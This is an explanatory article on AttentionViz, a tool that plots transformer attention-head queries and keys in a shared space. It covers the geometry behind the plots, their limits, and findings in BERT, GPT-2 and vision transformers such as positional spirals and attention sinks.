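# AttentionViz: a tool that plots transformer queries and keys in one shared space

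## What AttentionViz shows and how it is used

AttentionViz is an interactive visualization tool for transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each set how much information every part of an input draws from the other parts. AttentionViz draws one scatterplot per head, using data from many sentences or images, and a user can compare all of a model's heads on one screen. Catherine Yeh, Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu, Cynthia Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg built the tool at Harvard University and described it in *AttentionViz* (2023). They posted the paper in May 2023, presented it that October at IEEE VIS, a yearly conference on visualization research, and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* in January 2024.

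### Queries, keys and attention weights

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and square patches of an image in a vision transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the sentence or image. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention heads move information between tokens. Several heads work in parallel because tokens can relate to each other in several ways. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, "The brown capybara is sleeping now", "brown" and "capybara" are related as adjective and noun, and "capybara" and "is" as subject and verb. Different heads can pick up these two relations. One would expect little attention between "brown" and "now".

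Each head has two matrices of learned numbers, W_Q and W_K. Multiplying a token's vector by W_Q gives the token's query vector, and multiplying it by W_K gives its key vector. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token this one should draw on, and the key encodes what sort of token this one is. Both have 64 entries in the models that Yeh and colleagues studied, fewer than the original vector, so the two matrices in effect select the part of the information that this head uses. To score how strongly token x should draw on token y, the head takes the dot product of x's query and y's key (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries:

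f(x, y) = ⟨W_Q x, W_K y⟩ / √d

With 64 entries the divisor is 8. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores of one token into shares that sum to 1, the attention weights:

attn(x_i, x_j) = exp(f(x_i, x_j)) / Σ_k exp(f(x_i, x_k))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query of "is" scores 3 with the key of "capybara", 1 with "brown" and 0 with each of the four remaining words, including "is" itself. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and four 1s, for a total of 26.8. "Capybara" then gets 75 percent of the attention of "is", "brown" gets 10 percent and each of the others gets just under 4. The two-point difference in score between "capybara" and "brown" gives "capybara" about seven times as much attention. The important point for AttentionViz is that, for a given query, the key with the larger dot product always gets the larger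 weight.

An attention head uses its weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values, which carry the information that tokens pass on. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, write the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. AttentionViz plots only queries and keys, so a user can see that "is" attends heavily to "capybara", but not what information "is" receives from it. Yeh and colleagues left the values to future work because they saw no clear way to plot them together with queries and keys.

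AttentionViz came with three well-known models, all small by present standards. In BERT, from Google, any token can attend to any other. GPT-2, from OpenAI, generates text, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In the capybara example, "sleeping" and "now" would drop out of the sum, and the share of "capybara" would rise to 81 percent. ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Any patch can attend to any other, as with tokens in BERT. AttentionViz includes two versions, ViT-16 and ViT-32, which use patches of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels.

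### From one input at a time to many

Attention weights are easy to draw for a single sentence, and many tools did so before 2023, using heatmaps or lines between words. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes one of them, BertViz. Its basic view shows the sentence in two side-by-side columns and joins the words with lines that are heavier where the attention weight is larger. Vig used it on GPT-2 with a sentence about a doctor who asks a nurse a question. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor", a sign of possible gender bias. A second view shows thumbnails of every head in the model in a table. A third shows, entry by entry, how the query and key vectors produce the attention weights for one chosen token.

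BertViz could show all heads together, but only for one input. Vig counted 384 attention patterns per input for the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The smaller BERT in AttentionViz has 144 heads, so 200 sentences would still require 28,800 drawings. To check whether a head consistently links verbs to their subjects, a user has to go through the sentences one by one. Yeh and colleagues found the same limit in later systems such as Attention Flows and Dodrio, which make it easier to compare heads but still work from a single sentence.

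Research on image classifiers had run into this problem earlier. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compared studying single inputs to inspecting one tree at a time when one wants a map of the forest. To build their Activation Atlas, they ran a million photographs through a network, InceptionV1, and took one vector of neuron activity from a random spot in each. An algorithm arranged the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a small picture of what each average represented. The pictures range from animal heads through fur and legs to sand and open water, and a reader can start from the overview and zoom in. Yeh and colleagues name the atlas as an inspiration and wanted to make a similar "attention atlas", but theirs plots every vector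 in the sample as a separate point instead of averaging them.

AttentionViz plots all the queries and keys of one attention head, from many inputs, in the same space, called a joint embedding. Researchers had already plotted the vectors of tokens from many sentences together and found, for instance, that BERT's vectors for one word in different contexts form clusters that match the word's senses. Yeh and colleagues knew of no systematic attempt to do this for queries and keys. Another method, which searches for the images that most activate a given unit, had worked well on other parts of vision transformers but had not given useful results for queries and keys. Three years later, in *HeadVis*, which introduces Anthropic's own tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still singled out joint plots of queries and keys as the earlier work closest to theirs.

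### How the vectors become a plot

AttentionViz runs a sample of sentences or images through the model and records the query and key of every token for each head. A sentence of 25 tokens yields 50 vectors per head. After two adjustments that don't change the attention weights, a projection algorithm reduces the vectors from 64 dimensions to two or three. The user can choose among three algorithms, which give different pictures of the same head. PCA keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed mainly to keep close neighbours close.

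In the plot, a query near a key usually has a high dot product with it, so closeness roughly indicates attention. However, many neighbours in the plot come from different sentences, and tokens in different sentences never attend to each other. Their closeness only suggests that the head matches them. Because these matches also sit close together, a pattern that recurs across the sample appears as a shape.

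### The three views

A user starts in Matrix View, which shows the scatterplots of all heads in a grid. All the models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the grid has 144 plots, with the earliest layer in the top row. Users can switch between models, datasets, projection algorithms and colour schemes through menus, and can view the plots in two or three dimensions. Searching for a word highlights its occurrences in all 144 plots, which shows in which heads they cluster and in which they scatter. For images, users search by object labels, such as "dog" or "background", which come from DeepLabv3, an image-segmentation model separate from ViT.

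Colour does much of the work, because a bare cloud of points says little about why a head groups its tokens as it does.

| Colour scheme | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Query or key (the default) | Green for queries, pink for keys |
| Normalized position (text) | Position in the sentence divided by sentence length; lighter shades lie nearer the start |
| Discrete position (text) | Remainder of the position after division by 5; darker shades for queries, lighter for keys |
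| Norm | Length of the query or key vector |
| Row or column (images) | Where the patch sat in the image |
| Original patch (images) | No added colour; each point appears as the patch itself |

Colouring text tokens by normalized position shows gradual trends from the start of a sentence to its end, but gives neighbouring words almost the same shade. Colouring by discrete position makes neighbours easier to tell apart. Tokens 1, 6 and 11 get one colour, tokens 2, 7 and 12 the next, and so on. In a head where each token attends to the one after it, queries of one colour therefore sit beside keys of the next colour. In principle, an offset of one can't be distinguished from an offset of six by colour, but Yeh and colleagues report seeing no patterns with offsets above two or three. A user in doubt can hover over a point to read the token.

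Clicking on any plot opens Single View, which enlarges one head. The menus and search work as before, and any change of colour or projection carries over to the matrix. Each point is labelled with its token. Clicking a point highlights all the tokens of the same sentence or image, and the tool can also draw attention lines from queries to the keys they attend to. To keep the plot legible, it draws only the two strongest connections of each token. The lines alone do not show whether a head concentrates its attention on those two connections or spreads it evenly, in which case they would account for only 8 percent of the attention in a 25-token sentence.

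That is a reason to go on to the third view, which the same click opens in a side panel. For text, this is Sentence View, which follows the style of BertViz. It shows queries on the left and keys on the right, joined by lines whose opacity follows the attention weight. The user can also display the head's average attention pattern over the whole sample. Some tokens attract so much attention that other patterns are hard to see, especially the classification and separator tokens that BERT adds to its input and the first token in GPT-2. The user can hide these tokens, and the tool then rescales the remaining weights. This makes faint patterns visible but also inflates them. If the first token receives 90 percent of a word's attention and another word receives 6 percent, hiding the first token raises the other word's share to 60 percent.

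Image View does the same for vision transformers. It outlines the selected patch in the original image and overlays a heatmap whose transparency varies with the attention each region gets from that patch. The user can also replace the heatmap with arrows for the whole image. One option draws only the strongest connections, directly on the image. The other draws every connection with a weight above 0.1 beside the image, with thicker and darker arrows for larger weights. Yeh and colleagues tried drawing all the weights and found the result too crowded to read. With this threshold, a patch that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens gets no arrows, because each weight is only 0.02.

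### Data, computing cost and code

Yeh and colleagues sampled 200 random sentences from each text dataset, which gives about 10,000 points per head and about 1.4 million across the matrix. Their general-purpose text came from Wiki-Auto, a collection of Wikipedia sentences. They also used sentence pairs from the SuperGLUE benchmark for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The images came from the standard ImageNet and Microsoft COCO collections and from synthetic patterns of their own.

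The image samples are much smaller. A ViT-32 plot shows 1,000 points from 10 images, because the model divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and adds a classification token, and each of these 50 tokens has a query and a key. ViT-16 divides each image into 196 patches plus the classification token, so four images yield 1,576 points. Yeh and colleagues consider a random sample of a few thousand tokens enough to show large-scale patterns, though they expect more data to reveal finer distinctions of meaning. That seems reasonable for text, but four photographs are a weak basis for saying what a head does with images in general, however many points they produce, because patches from one photograph share its subject and lighting.

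Preparing one text dataset for BERT or GPT-2 took about three hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a ViT-32 dataset took about half an hour. The web interface loads the finished projections and attention weights from files, which takes about six seconds for a text dataset and ten for ViT-16. Because the results are computed in advance, users cannot enter their own sentences and see where the queries and keys are plotted.

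Yeh and colleagues released a public demo site with the paper and put the code on GitHub as catherinesyeh/attention-viz. To run the tool on their own computer, users copy the code, download a separate folder of prepared data, start one Python program that serves the data and a second program for the interface, and open the result in a browser. The paper describes the system as open to new models and datasets, but the setup instructions cover only the prepared data and include no steps for adding either.

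## How distance is made to stand for attention

Each AttentionViz plot starts from a joint embedding of queries and keys. For a BERT head and the Wikipedia sample, this embedding holds about 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys in the same 64-dimensional space. Transformers use the dot products of queries and keys, not their distances, so Yeh and colleagues have to justify treating closeness as a sign of attention. Their argument depends on two adjustments to the vectors.

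### From dot products to distances

The argument begins with the softmax, which gives a larger weight to the key with the larger dot product. The next step is geometry. For any query q and key k, the squared distance between them is

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2⟨q, k⟩

where |q| is the length, or norm, of q. If all queries and keys had the same norm, the first two terms would be constant, and a larger dot product would always mean a smaller distance. The same goes for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because the dot product equals |q||k| times that cosine. With equal norms, the key nearest to a query would be the one it attends to most.

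For a single query, only the keys need equal norms, since the query's own norm is the same in every comparison. But people reading a scatterplot also compare one query with another, so the queries need equal norms too.

Real norms vary, so distance follows the dot product only roughly. The two adjustments make the match closer without affecting attention.

### Moving the keys

In some heads the queries and keys form two separate clouds, and no key lies near any query. Key translation closes the gap by adding one constant vector v to all keys of the head. The dot product of a query with a moved key is

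⟨q, k + v⟩ = ⟨q, k⟩ + ⟨q, v⟩

The extra term ⟨q, v⟩ depends on the query but not on the key, so it changes all of that query's scores by the same amount, a. In the softmax, this multiplies every exponential by eᵃ. That factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the attention weights don't change. Yeh and colleagues choose v so that the queries and the keys have the same average position.

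Suppose a head has two queries, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and two keys, A = (5, 1) and B = (5, −1). This example leaves out the division by √d. The queries average to (0, 0) and the keys to (5, 0), so v is (−5, 0). Adding v moves A to (0, 1) and B to (0, −1).

| Query and key | Attention weight | Dot product before | Cosine before | Dot product after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and A | 0.98 | 7 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.89 |
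| (1, 2) and B | 0.02 | 3 | 0.26 | −2 | −0.89 |
| (−1, −2) and A | 0.02 | −7 | −0.61 | −2 | −0.89 |
| (−1, −2) and B | 0.98 | −3 | −0.26 | 2 | 0.89 |

Before the move, key B is closer in angle to the query that gives it almost no attention than to the query that gives it 98 percent of its attention. After the move, each query is close to the key it attends to most and far from the other key, although the attention weights have not changed.

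The same trick does not work on queries. Adding a vector u to a query adds ⟨u, k⟩ to its score with each key k, which differs from key to key. In *Visualizing Attention*, a project page about her part of the work, Cynthia Chen mentions shifting both queries and keys, but in general only the keys can be shifted without changing the attention weights.

The gap between the clouds may be partly an accident of training. BERT, GPT-2 and ViT add a learned constant, called a bias, to every key in a head. By the derivation above, this constant has no effect on attention, so nothing in the training task draws the keys towards the queries. A similar gap appears in newer models. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolated the part of the queries and keys that encodes categories such as fruits and animals in some heads of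 Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. When they plotted it with PCA, the main direction of variation separated keys from queries. In the next two directions, the categories had matching arrangements in both clouds, which is the kind of situation where key translation helps most.

### Rescaling queries and keys

Key translation gives the two clouds a common centre but does not make them the same size. In GPT-2, queries tend to be much shorter than keys, so a head's queries could still form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. The other adjustment, query-key scaling, addresses this mismatch by multiplying every query by a number c and every key by 1/c, which leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, if the queries have length 2 and the keys length 8, c = 2 gives both length 4.

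Scaling alone does not change the angle between two vectors, so it affects cosine distance only because translation follows it. Suppose the queries are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the keys are (0, 4) and (0, −4). Translation alone moves the keys to (3, 4) and (3, −4), and their cosines with the query (3, 1) are 0.82 and 0.32. Scaling first by c = 2 moves the queries to (6, 2) and (6, −2), and after scaling and translation the keys are at the same two points. The cosines are then 1 and 0.8. The preferred key is now as close to the query as possible, but the other key is closer too, so it is not obvious which version makes the better plot.

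Yeh and colleagues choose c using a correlation that gives more weight to close pairs, since those are the ones users look at. As Cynthia Chen describes the procedure, for each candidate value of c they keep only the query-key pairs whose distance dᵢ is below a threshold d and give each pair the weight (d − dᵢ)². A pair halfway to the threshold therefore gets a quarter of the weight of a pair at distance zero. They then compute the weighted correlation between distance and dot product and pick the c that brings it closest to −1. The threshold was the "0.5 percentile" of the head's distances, which, taken literally, leaves only the closest half percent of pairs.

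Chen tried seven values of c between 0.2 and 5, so the choice is coarse. She also tried two other criteria, one that adjusts the correlation for the number of pairs below the threshold and one that sets c from the ratio of the median query norm to the median key norm. In the two heads she shows, the count-adjusted correlation gave a c at which the clouds overlapped. She left open whether any correlation between distance and dot product is the best measure of a good plot.

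### How closely distance follows the dot product

To test the idea, Yeh and colleagues ranked each head's query-key pairs by cosine distance and by dot product, then compared the two orders using Spearman rank correlation. The correlation is −1 if the closest pair has the largest dot product, the next closest the next largest, and so on. The mean over heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 on Wiki-Auto sentences, and −0.873 for ViT-32 and −0.884 for ViT-16 on COCO images. One BERT head that they show in detail reached −0.983. They also tried Euclidean distance when making the t-SNE and UMAP plots, but this generally gave weaker correlations.

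AttentionViz does not state outright whether these figures were computed before or after projection. Before is much more likely, because cosine distance depends on angles measured from the origin, and the origin of a t-SNE or UMAP plot has no particular meaning. If the figures were computed before projection, they describe the 64-dimensional vectors and do not include the distortion that projection adds.

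The test also uses dot products rather than attention weights. This matters when the pairs come from many queries, because softmax normalizes each query's scores separately. In the table above, the four pairs have a perfect correlation of −1 even before the keys move. But the query (−1, −2) then has a dot product of −3 with the key that gets nearly all its attention, while (1, 2) has a dot product of 3 with a key that gets almost none.

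A strong correlation is also no evidence that a head has a meaningful pattern, because cosine distance and dot product differ only by the norms. If the norms were all equal, the correlation would be exactly −1 for any head. Even random vectors with 64 independent, normally distributed entries would come within a hundredth of −1, since their norms vary little. The correlations do show how much uneven norms disturb the order of the pairs, and the disturbance is clearly larger in GPT-2 than in BERT. Unlike the choice of c, they give no extra weight to close pairs, so the many distant pairs that get almost no attention count as much as the few that get most of it.

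### Where nearness misleads

A key with a large norm can get more attention than a key closer to the query. Suppose that in some head the query and key clouds already share a centre, and that a query at (1, 0) has two keys to attend to, at (1, 0) and (3, 3). The first key is at the same point as the query, but their dot product is only 1. The second is at an angle of 45 degrees to the query, but their dot product is 3, so it gets 88 percent of the attention and the first gets 12 percent. Colouring the plot by norm helps to spot such keys.

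Distance can also mislead because a key's share of attention depends on how the query scores with the other keys in the sentence. If a query in a 25-token sentence scores 2 with one key and 0 with all the others, that key gets 24 percent of its attention. If one of the other keys scores 5 instead, the first key's share drops to 4 percent, although its distance from the query has not changed.

Most neighbours in the plot come from different sentences, so they can never attend to each other. In a sample of 200 sentences of 25 tokens, a query shares its sentence with 25 of the 5,000 keys, or half a percent. In GPT-2, a query can attend to only 13 of those 25 on average, because it cannot attend to later tokens, even those whose keys lie right beside it in the plot. The head might not match two neighbours from different sentences even if their tokens occurred together, because a token's query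 and key depend on its position and, after the first layer, on the words around it.

### The same attention with different distances

A deeper difficulty is that a head's behaviour does not determine the distance between its queries and keys. Take any invertible matrix M, replace every query q by Mᵀq and every key k by M⁻¹k, and all dot products stay the same:

(Mᵀq)ᵀ(M⁻¹k) = qᵀMM⁻¹k = qᵀk

However, distances and angles can change drastically. Let q and k both be (1, 1), so that their cosine is 1, and let M multiply the first entry by 10 and the second by 0.1. Multiplying the query by M gives (10, 0.1), and multiplying the key by M's inverse gives (0.1, 10). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine is now about 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular. Building M into W_Q and its inverse into W_K gives a model with the same output as the original for every input but different AttentionViz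 plots.

Query-key scaling is the special case in which M multiplies every entry of a vector by the same number c. For a head with 64-entry queries and keys, M is a 64-by-64 matrix, so it has 4,096 degrees of freedom. Rotations account for 2,016 of these and don't change distances. The other 2,080 affect distances, and choosing c fixes one of them.

The Spearman test could miss a bad case. Suppose M multiplies half of the entries by 10 and the other half by 0.1. For the random vectors described above, this would shrink the typical cosine between a query and a key about fiftyfold, leaving the two clouds nearly perpendicular. But the norms would still be fairly even, and the rank correlation would stay within about 0.01 of −1.

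In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had written the attention pattern as softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x), which explains this freedom. Queries and keys do not appear in the formula. The weights enter it only as the product W_QᵀW_K, and M cancels out of that product. McCormick (2025) quotes them as saying that queries and keys can be thought of as "intermediate results" in the computation. They are computed separately for efficiency. In the smaller BERT, the full product for one head would have about 590,000 entries, compared with about 98,000 for W_Q and W_K together.

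Even if queries and keys are by-products, the distance between them can mean something, because training can favour some choices of M over others. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies the same freedom in simple recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. It compares two ways of penalizing large numbers during training. When the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, the cosines are arbitrary, and one permitted choice gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Penalizing each matrix separately makes the cosines unique.

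Transformer training commonly includes weight decay, which penalizes W_Q and W_K separately. This discourages lopsided choices such as the one above, where M raises the combined squared length of the query and key from 4 to about 200. There is therefore some reason to expect moderate coordinates in trained models, but no guarantee. Steck and colleagues proved their result for linear models and expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because their training combines several kinds of penalty. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if all vectors must have length 1. BERT and GPT-2 do not require this of their queries and keys.

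*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends prioritizing quantities that stay the same under all such changes of coordinates. Attention weights qualify, but query-key distance does not, because it depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. Distance can suggest which tokens a head matches, but a user has to check this against the weights in Sentence View or Image View. A plot in which queries and keys stay far apart is especially weak evidence, since a different M might bring them together. Tight clusters of keys alone are somewhat safer. M⁻¹ acts on all keys in the same way, so keys that coincide in one set of coordinates coincide in every other.

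### Rotary position encoding

In BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, a token's vector already contains information about its position when the head computes the query and key, so key translation works as described. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common method for standard multi-head attention and its grouped variant. The head divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse in Large Diffusion Vision-Language* (2026) gives the score as qᵀR(n − m)k, where R(n − m) is a rotation that depends only on how far apart the tokens are.

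Adding v to the keys before this rotation adds qᵀR(n − m)v to the score. This term depends on the key's position, so it doesn't cancel in the softmax. Suppose a pair of entries turns by 90 degrees per position, and both q and v are (1, 0) in that pair. The extra term is 1 for a key at the query's own position and −1 for a key two positions away. If the two keys had equal scores before v was added, their shares of attention relative to each other would change from 50 percent each to 88 and 12 percent. Adding v after the rotation is harmless because every key's score then changes by the same amount. Scaling by c is harmless at either stage.

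For such models, AttentionViz would therefore have to record queries and keys after the rotation. Its plots would then mix content with position more directly, because two keys that were identical before the rotation would appear at different points if their tokens were at different positions.

Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that coordinate changes preserving attention scores at every offset can only rotate each pair of entries and rescale it by a positive number. In a head with 64 entries, that leaves 32 free numbers that affect distances, compared with 2,080 without rotary encoding. Distances in newer models are therefore less arbitrary, though still not fixed.

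Bento computes a number, ρ, directly from W_Q and W_K, without using distances. It measures how strongly the rotation can alter a head's scores. Across four models, ρ had correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head behaves as an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. Changes of coordinates that preserve the scores do not affect ρ, but adding a constant to all of a query's scores can, even though this operation is harmless and key translation relies on it.

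## What the plots revealed in BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers

### Spirals, clumps and overlapping points in BERT

Some of BERT's 144 scatterplots have shapes that stand out even in the overview. Yeh and colleagues call these shapes visual traces and matched several of them to kinds of attention. For example, several heads in layer 3 appear as spirals in the t-SNE plots. When the team coloured one of these, L3 H9 (head 9 of layer 3, counting from zero), by position in the sentence, they saw that positions increase from the outside of the spiral to the inside. In Sentence View, they confirmed that tokens in this head tend to attend to the next token.

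In other heads, such as L2 H0, the points form many small clumps. The colours that repeat every five positions showed that tokens here also attend to the next one, often more strictly than in the spirals, where attention can go to several nearby positions. This is geometrically plausible, because queries at position 7 that lie close only to the keys at position 8 would form a separate clump with them, whereas queries that also lie fairly close to the keys at positions 7 and 9 would join the clumps into a curve.

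Yeh and colleagues trace the spiral to the position vectors that a transformer adds to its input, which they describe as trigonometric functions on a helix-like curve. That description fits the original 2017 transformer, but BERT and GPT-2 learn their position vectors. For *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), Song and Zhong ran 6,400 text sequences through each model and averaged the token vectors at each position, which largely cancelled out the content of the text. In most layers, the averages formed a smooth, often spiral curve confined to about a dozen dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) also shows a helix in GPT-2, so the shape evidently emerges in training without being built in.

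A spiral in a head's input can therefore carry over to its queries and keys, because W_Q and W_K are linear maps and a linear map of a spiral is usually still a spiral, though a squashed one. The shape indicates that the head's queries and keys encode position. Whether tokens attend to the next token, the previous one or themselves depends on how the query spiral lines up with the key spiral.

Newer models may not produce the same trace. Song and Zhong found that the position component was about 0.8 times as large as the token vectors as a whole in BERT and GPT-2, but only 0.07 to 0.21 times as large in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. The attention patterns themselves still occur in rotary models. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes heads in Google's Gemma 7B in which tokens attend to themselves or to the previous token.

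In BERT heads where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens typically attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word. Up close, these heads show clusters of words with related meanings. In L2 H6, for example, the search results for a word fall mainly into one cluster, whereas in spiral and clumped heads they scatter across the plot because the same word occurs at many positions. For heads without a distinctive shape, Yeh and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that search results in few clusters indicate attention based on meaning, while results in many clusters indicate attention based on position.

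Researchers already knew some of these patterns from heatmaps of single sentences. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) describes heads with a dominant diagonal stripe, where tokens attend to themselves or close neighbours, and heads with a vertical stripe, where many tokens attend to the same one. AttentionViz added a way to spot the positional heads throughout a model and to see that their pattern holds across 200 sentences.

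Later work offers a partial explanation for the overlap. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) showed that BERT-style training, in which a model fills in missing words using the words on both sides, pushes the combined matrix W_QᵀW_K towards symmetry. When the matrix is symmetric, two tokens get the same score whichever one supplies the query. The researchers found more symmetry in models trained this way than in GPT-like models, across text, images and audio.

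But two tokens can attend to each other without attending to themselves. For example, with the symmetric matrix that swaps the two entries of a vector, (1, 0) scores 0 with itself and 1 with (0, 1). *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) shows that the symmetric part of a head's matrix has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues. Attention scores are higher between tokens that are similar along directions with positive eigenvalues, or opposite along directions with negative ones. Symmetry therefore helps explain why queries and keys overlap in a plot, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

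### The sandwich in sentence-pair data

BERT's traces looked much the same on different datasets, except that some later layers produced a layered plot, which Yeh and colleagues call a "sandwich", on the sentence pairs from SuperGLUE. In layer 8, head 9, queries and keys from the start of the text lie on top, followed by those from the end in reverse order. Sentence View showed that the start, middle and end of the text receive the most attention, and that most queries attend to keys in their own sentence. The team concluded that such heads can find the midpoint of a text and tell its two sentences apart, which is useful for judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

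The sandwich pattern may come more from the input format than from the entailment task. BERT normally receives a sentence pair with a separator token in the middle and a marker on every token showing which sentence it belongs to. The team used the pretrained model, which was not trained specifically on entailment but had learned to judge whether one passage follows another in a document. Pairs of unrelated sentences would be a good test. If the pattern still appears, it marks sentence boundaries rather than a comparison of meanings.

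### Possible induction heads in BERT

Outside the paper, the team reported two BERT heads that might be induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers. Suppose A is followed by B, and A later appears again. In the earlier layer, a head attends from B to A and adds to B's vector the information that A came before it. In the later layer, the query of the second A matches the key of B, and the induction head copies B.

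In BERT's head L8 H2, a hyphen attends to the numbers 8 and 10, which came before other hyphens in the text. In L9 H9, a token attends to what followed another occurrence of the same token. Both patterns are possible because BERT can attend in both directions. The team described L8 H2 as standard copying and L9 H9 as a potential "reverse" induction head, but by the usual definition L9 H9 is the standard pattern and L8 H2 is the reverse. The team asked for more work to validate the observation.

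In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) have since found such heads in small models that, like BERT, fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They tested the models on sequences of random tokens repeated once, so that only copying could help. In two-layer models, the repetition made the correct token about sixty times more probable (geometric mean), whether the other copy came before or after the hidden token. One first-layer head recorded the hidden token's left neighbour, another recorded its right neighbour, and second-layer heads used this information to find the correct token. Disabling either first-layer head removed roughly half of the benefit of repetition.

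This makes induction heads in BERT more plausible, but the evidence for L8 H2 and L9 H9 still only shows where tokens attend. An induction head must also copy what it finds, which depends on the value vectors that AttentionViz leaves out. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that build induction heads and found that a score based on attention alone worked worse than one that included copying. The obvious next step for BERT would be to disable the two heads and see whether the model gets worse at filling gaps in repeated text.

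### Unequal norms in GPT-2

In early layers of GPT-2, such as in layer 1, head 8, some clouds of queries and keys stayed apart even after Yeh and colleagues had given them a common centre. Colouring the points by norm showed that this happened because one kind of vector was much longer than the other in many heads. Averaged over all heads, the mean query norm minus the mean key norm was −4.59 in GPT-2 and 0.41 in BERT. Heads with longer queries and heads with longer keys partly cancel out in these averages, so the typical gap within a head may be larger in both models.

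The gap does not affect attention by itself, since query-key scaling could close it without changing any dot product. Part of it may come from the constant bias that GPT-2 adds to all keys of a head, and that bias does not affect attention either.

If queries and keys both grow, however, attention becomes more concentrated. Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 0 with two keys, which gives them 73 and 27 percent of its attention. Doubling the length of all queries and keys quadruples the scores, and the split becomes 98 to 2. If growth continues, the softmax saturates. Almost all attention goes to one key, and small changes in the scores barely alter the split, so training gets little signal for correcting it.

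Yeh and colleagues noted that, after they had made their observation, Dehghani and others reported in a 2023 paper that out-of-control query and key norms were a cause of serious training instability. That paper was about a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. The finding is a reason to watch the size of the norms, but it doesn't show that a lopsided ratio like GPT-2's is a fault.

Query-key normalization is a common remedy, and *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reducing saturation. In its simplest form, the head rescales every query and key to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a learned number g, so all scores lie between −g and g. The equal norms are also the ideal case for AttentionViz, which then doesn't need to move or rescale the vectors itself.

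### First-token attention in GPT-2

In many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, most attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Vig and Belinkov briefly described this in 2019 as a null position that heads attend to when nothing in the text is relevant, but Yeh and colleagues still considered it underexplored in 2023. The pattern is now called an "attention sink" and has since become its own research field, with a first survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

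*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains in detail how the first token becomes an attention sink in the smallest GPT-2, the one in AttentionViz. The explanation starts from the bias that each head adds to all its queries. Unlike the bias on the keys, this bias affects attention, because it gives higher scores to keys that point in its direction, as the first token's key does in GPT-2.

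This happens because the first layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, turns the first token's position vector into one with three very large entries out of 768. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key that lines up with the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 passages of 40 tokens each, from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the attention that tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first token, averaged over the fourth to eleventh layers, and then disabled parts of the model.

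| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 56% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 2% |
| Zero all query biases | 25% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28% |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three large entries | 37% |
| Zero three randomly chosen parts of the key matrices | 56% |

The first token therefore attracts attention because of its position rather than its content. This explanation isn't complete, since the first token still attracts a good deal of attention without the query biases. It also doesn't carry over directly to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in transformers that lack query biases, MLPs or position encoding.

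It is less clear why training produces the effect so reliably. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that in models like GPT-2, every later token can attend to the first, while the first can attend only to itself, so other tokens never alter it. This makes the first token a stable place to send surplus attention, which is one reason the effect occurs there.

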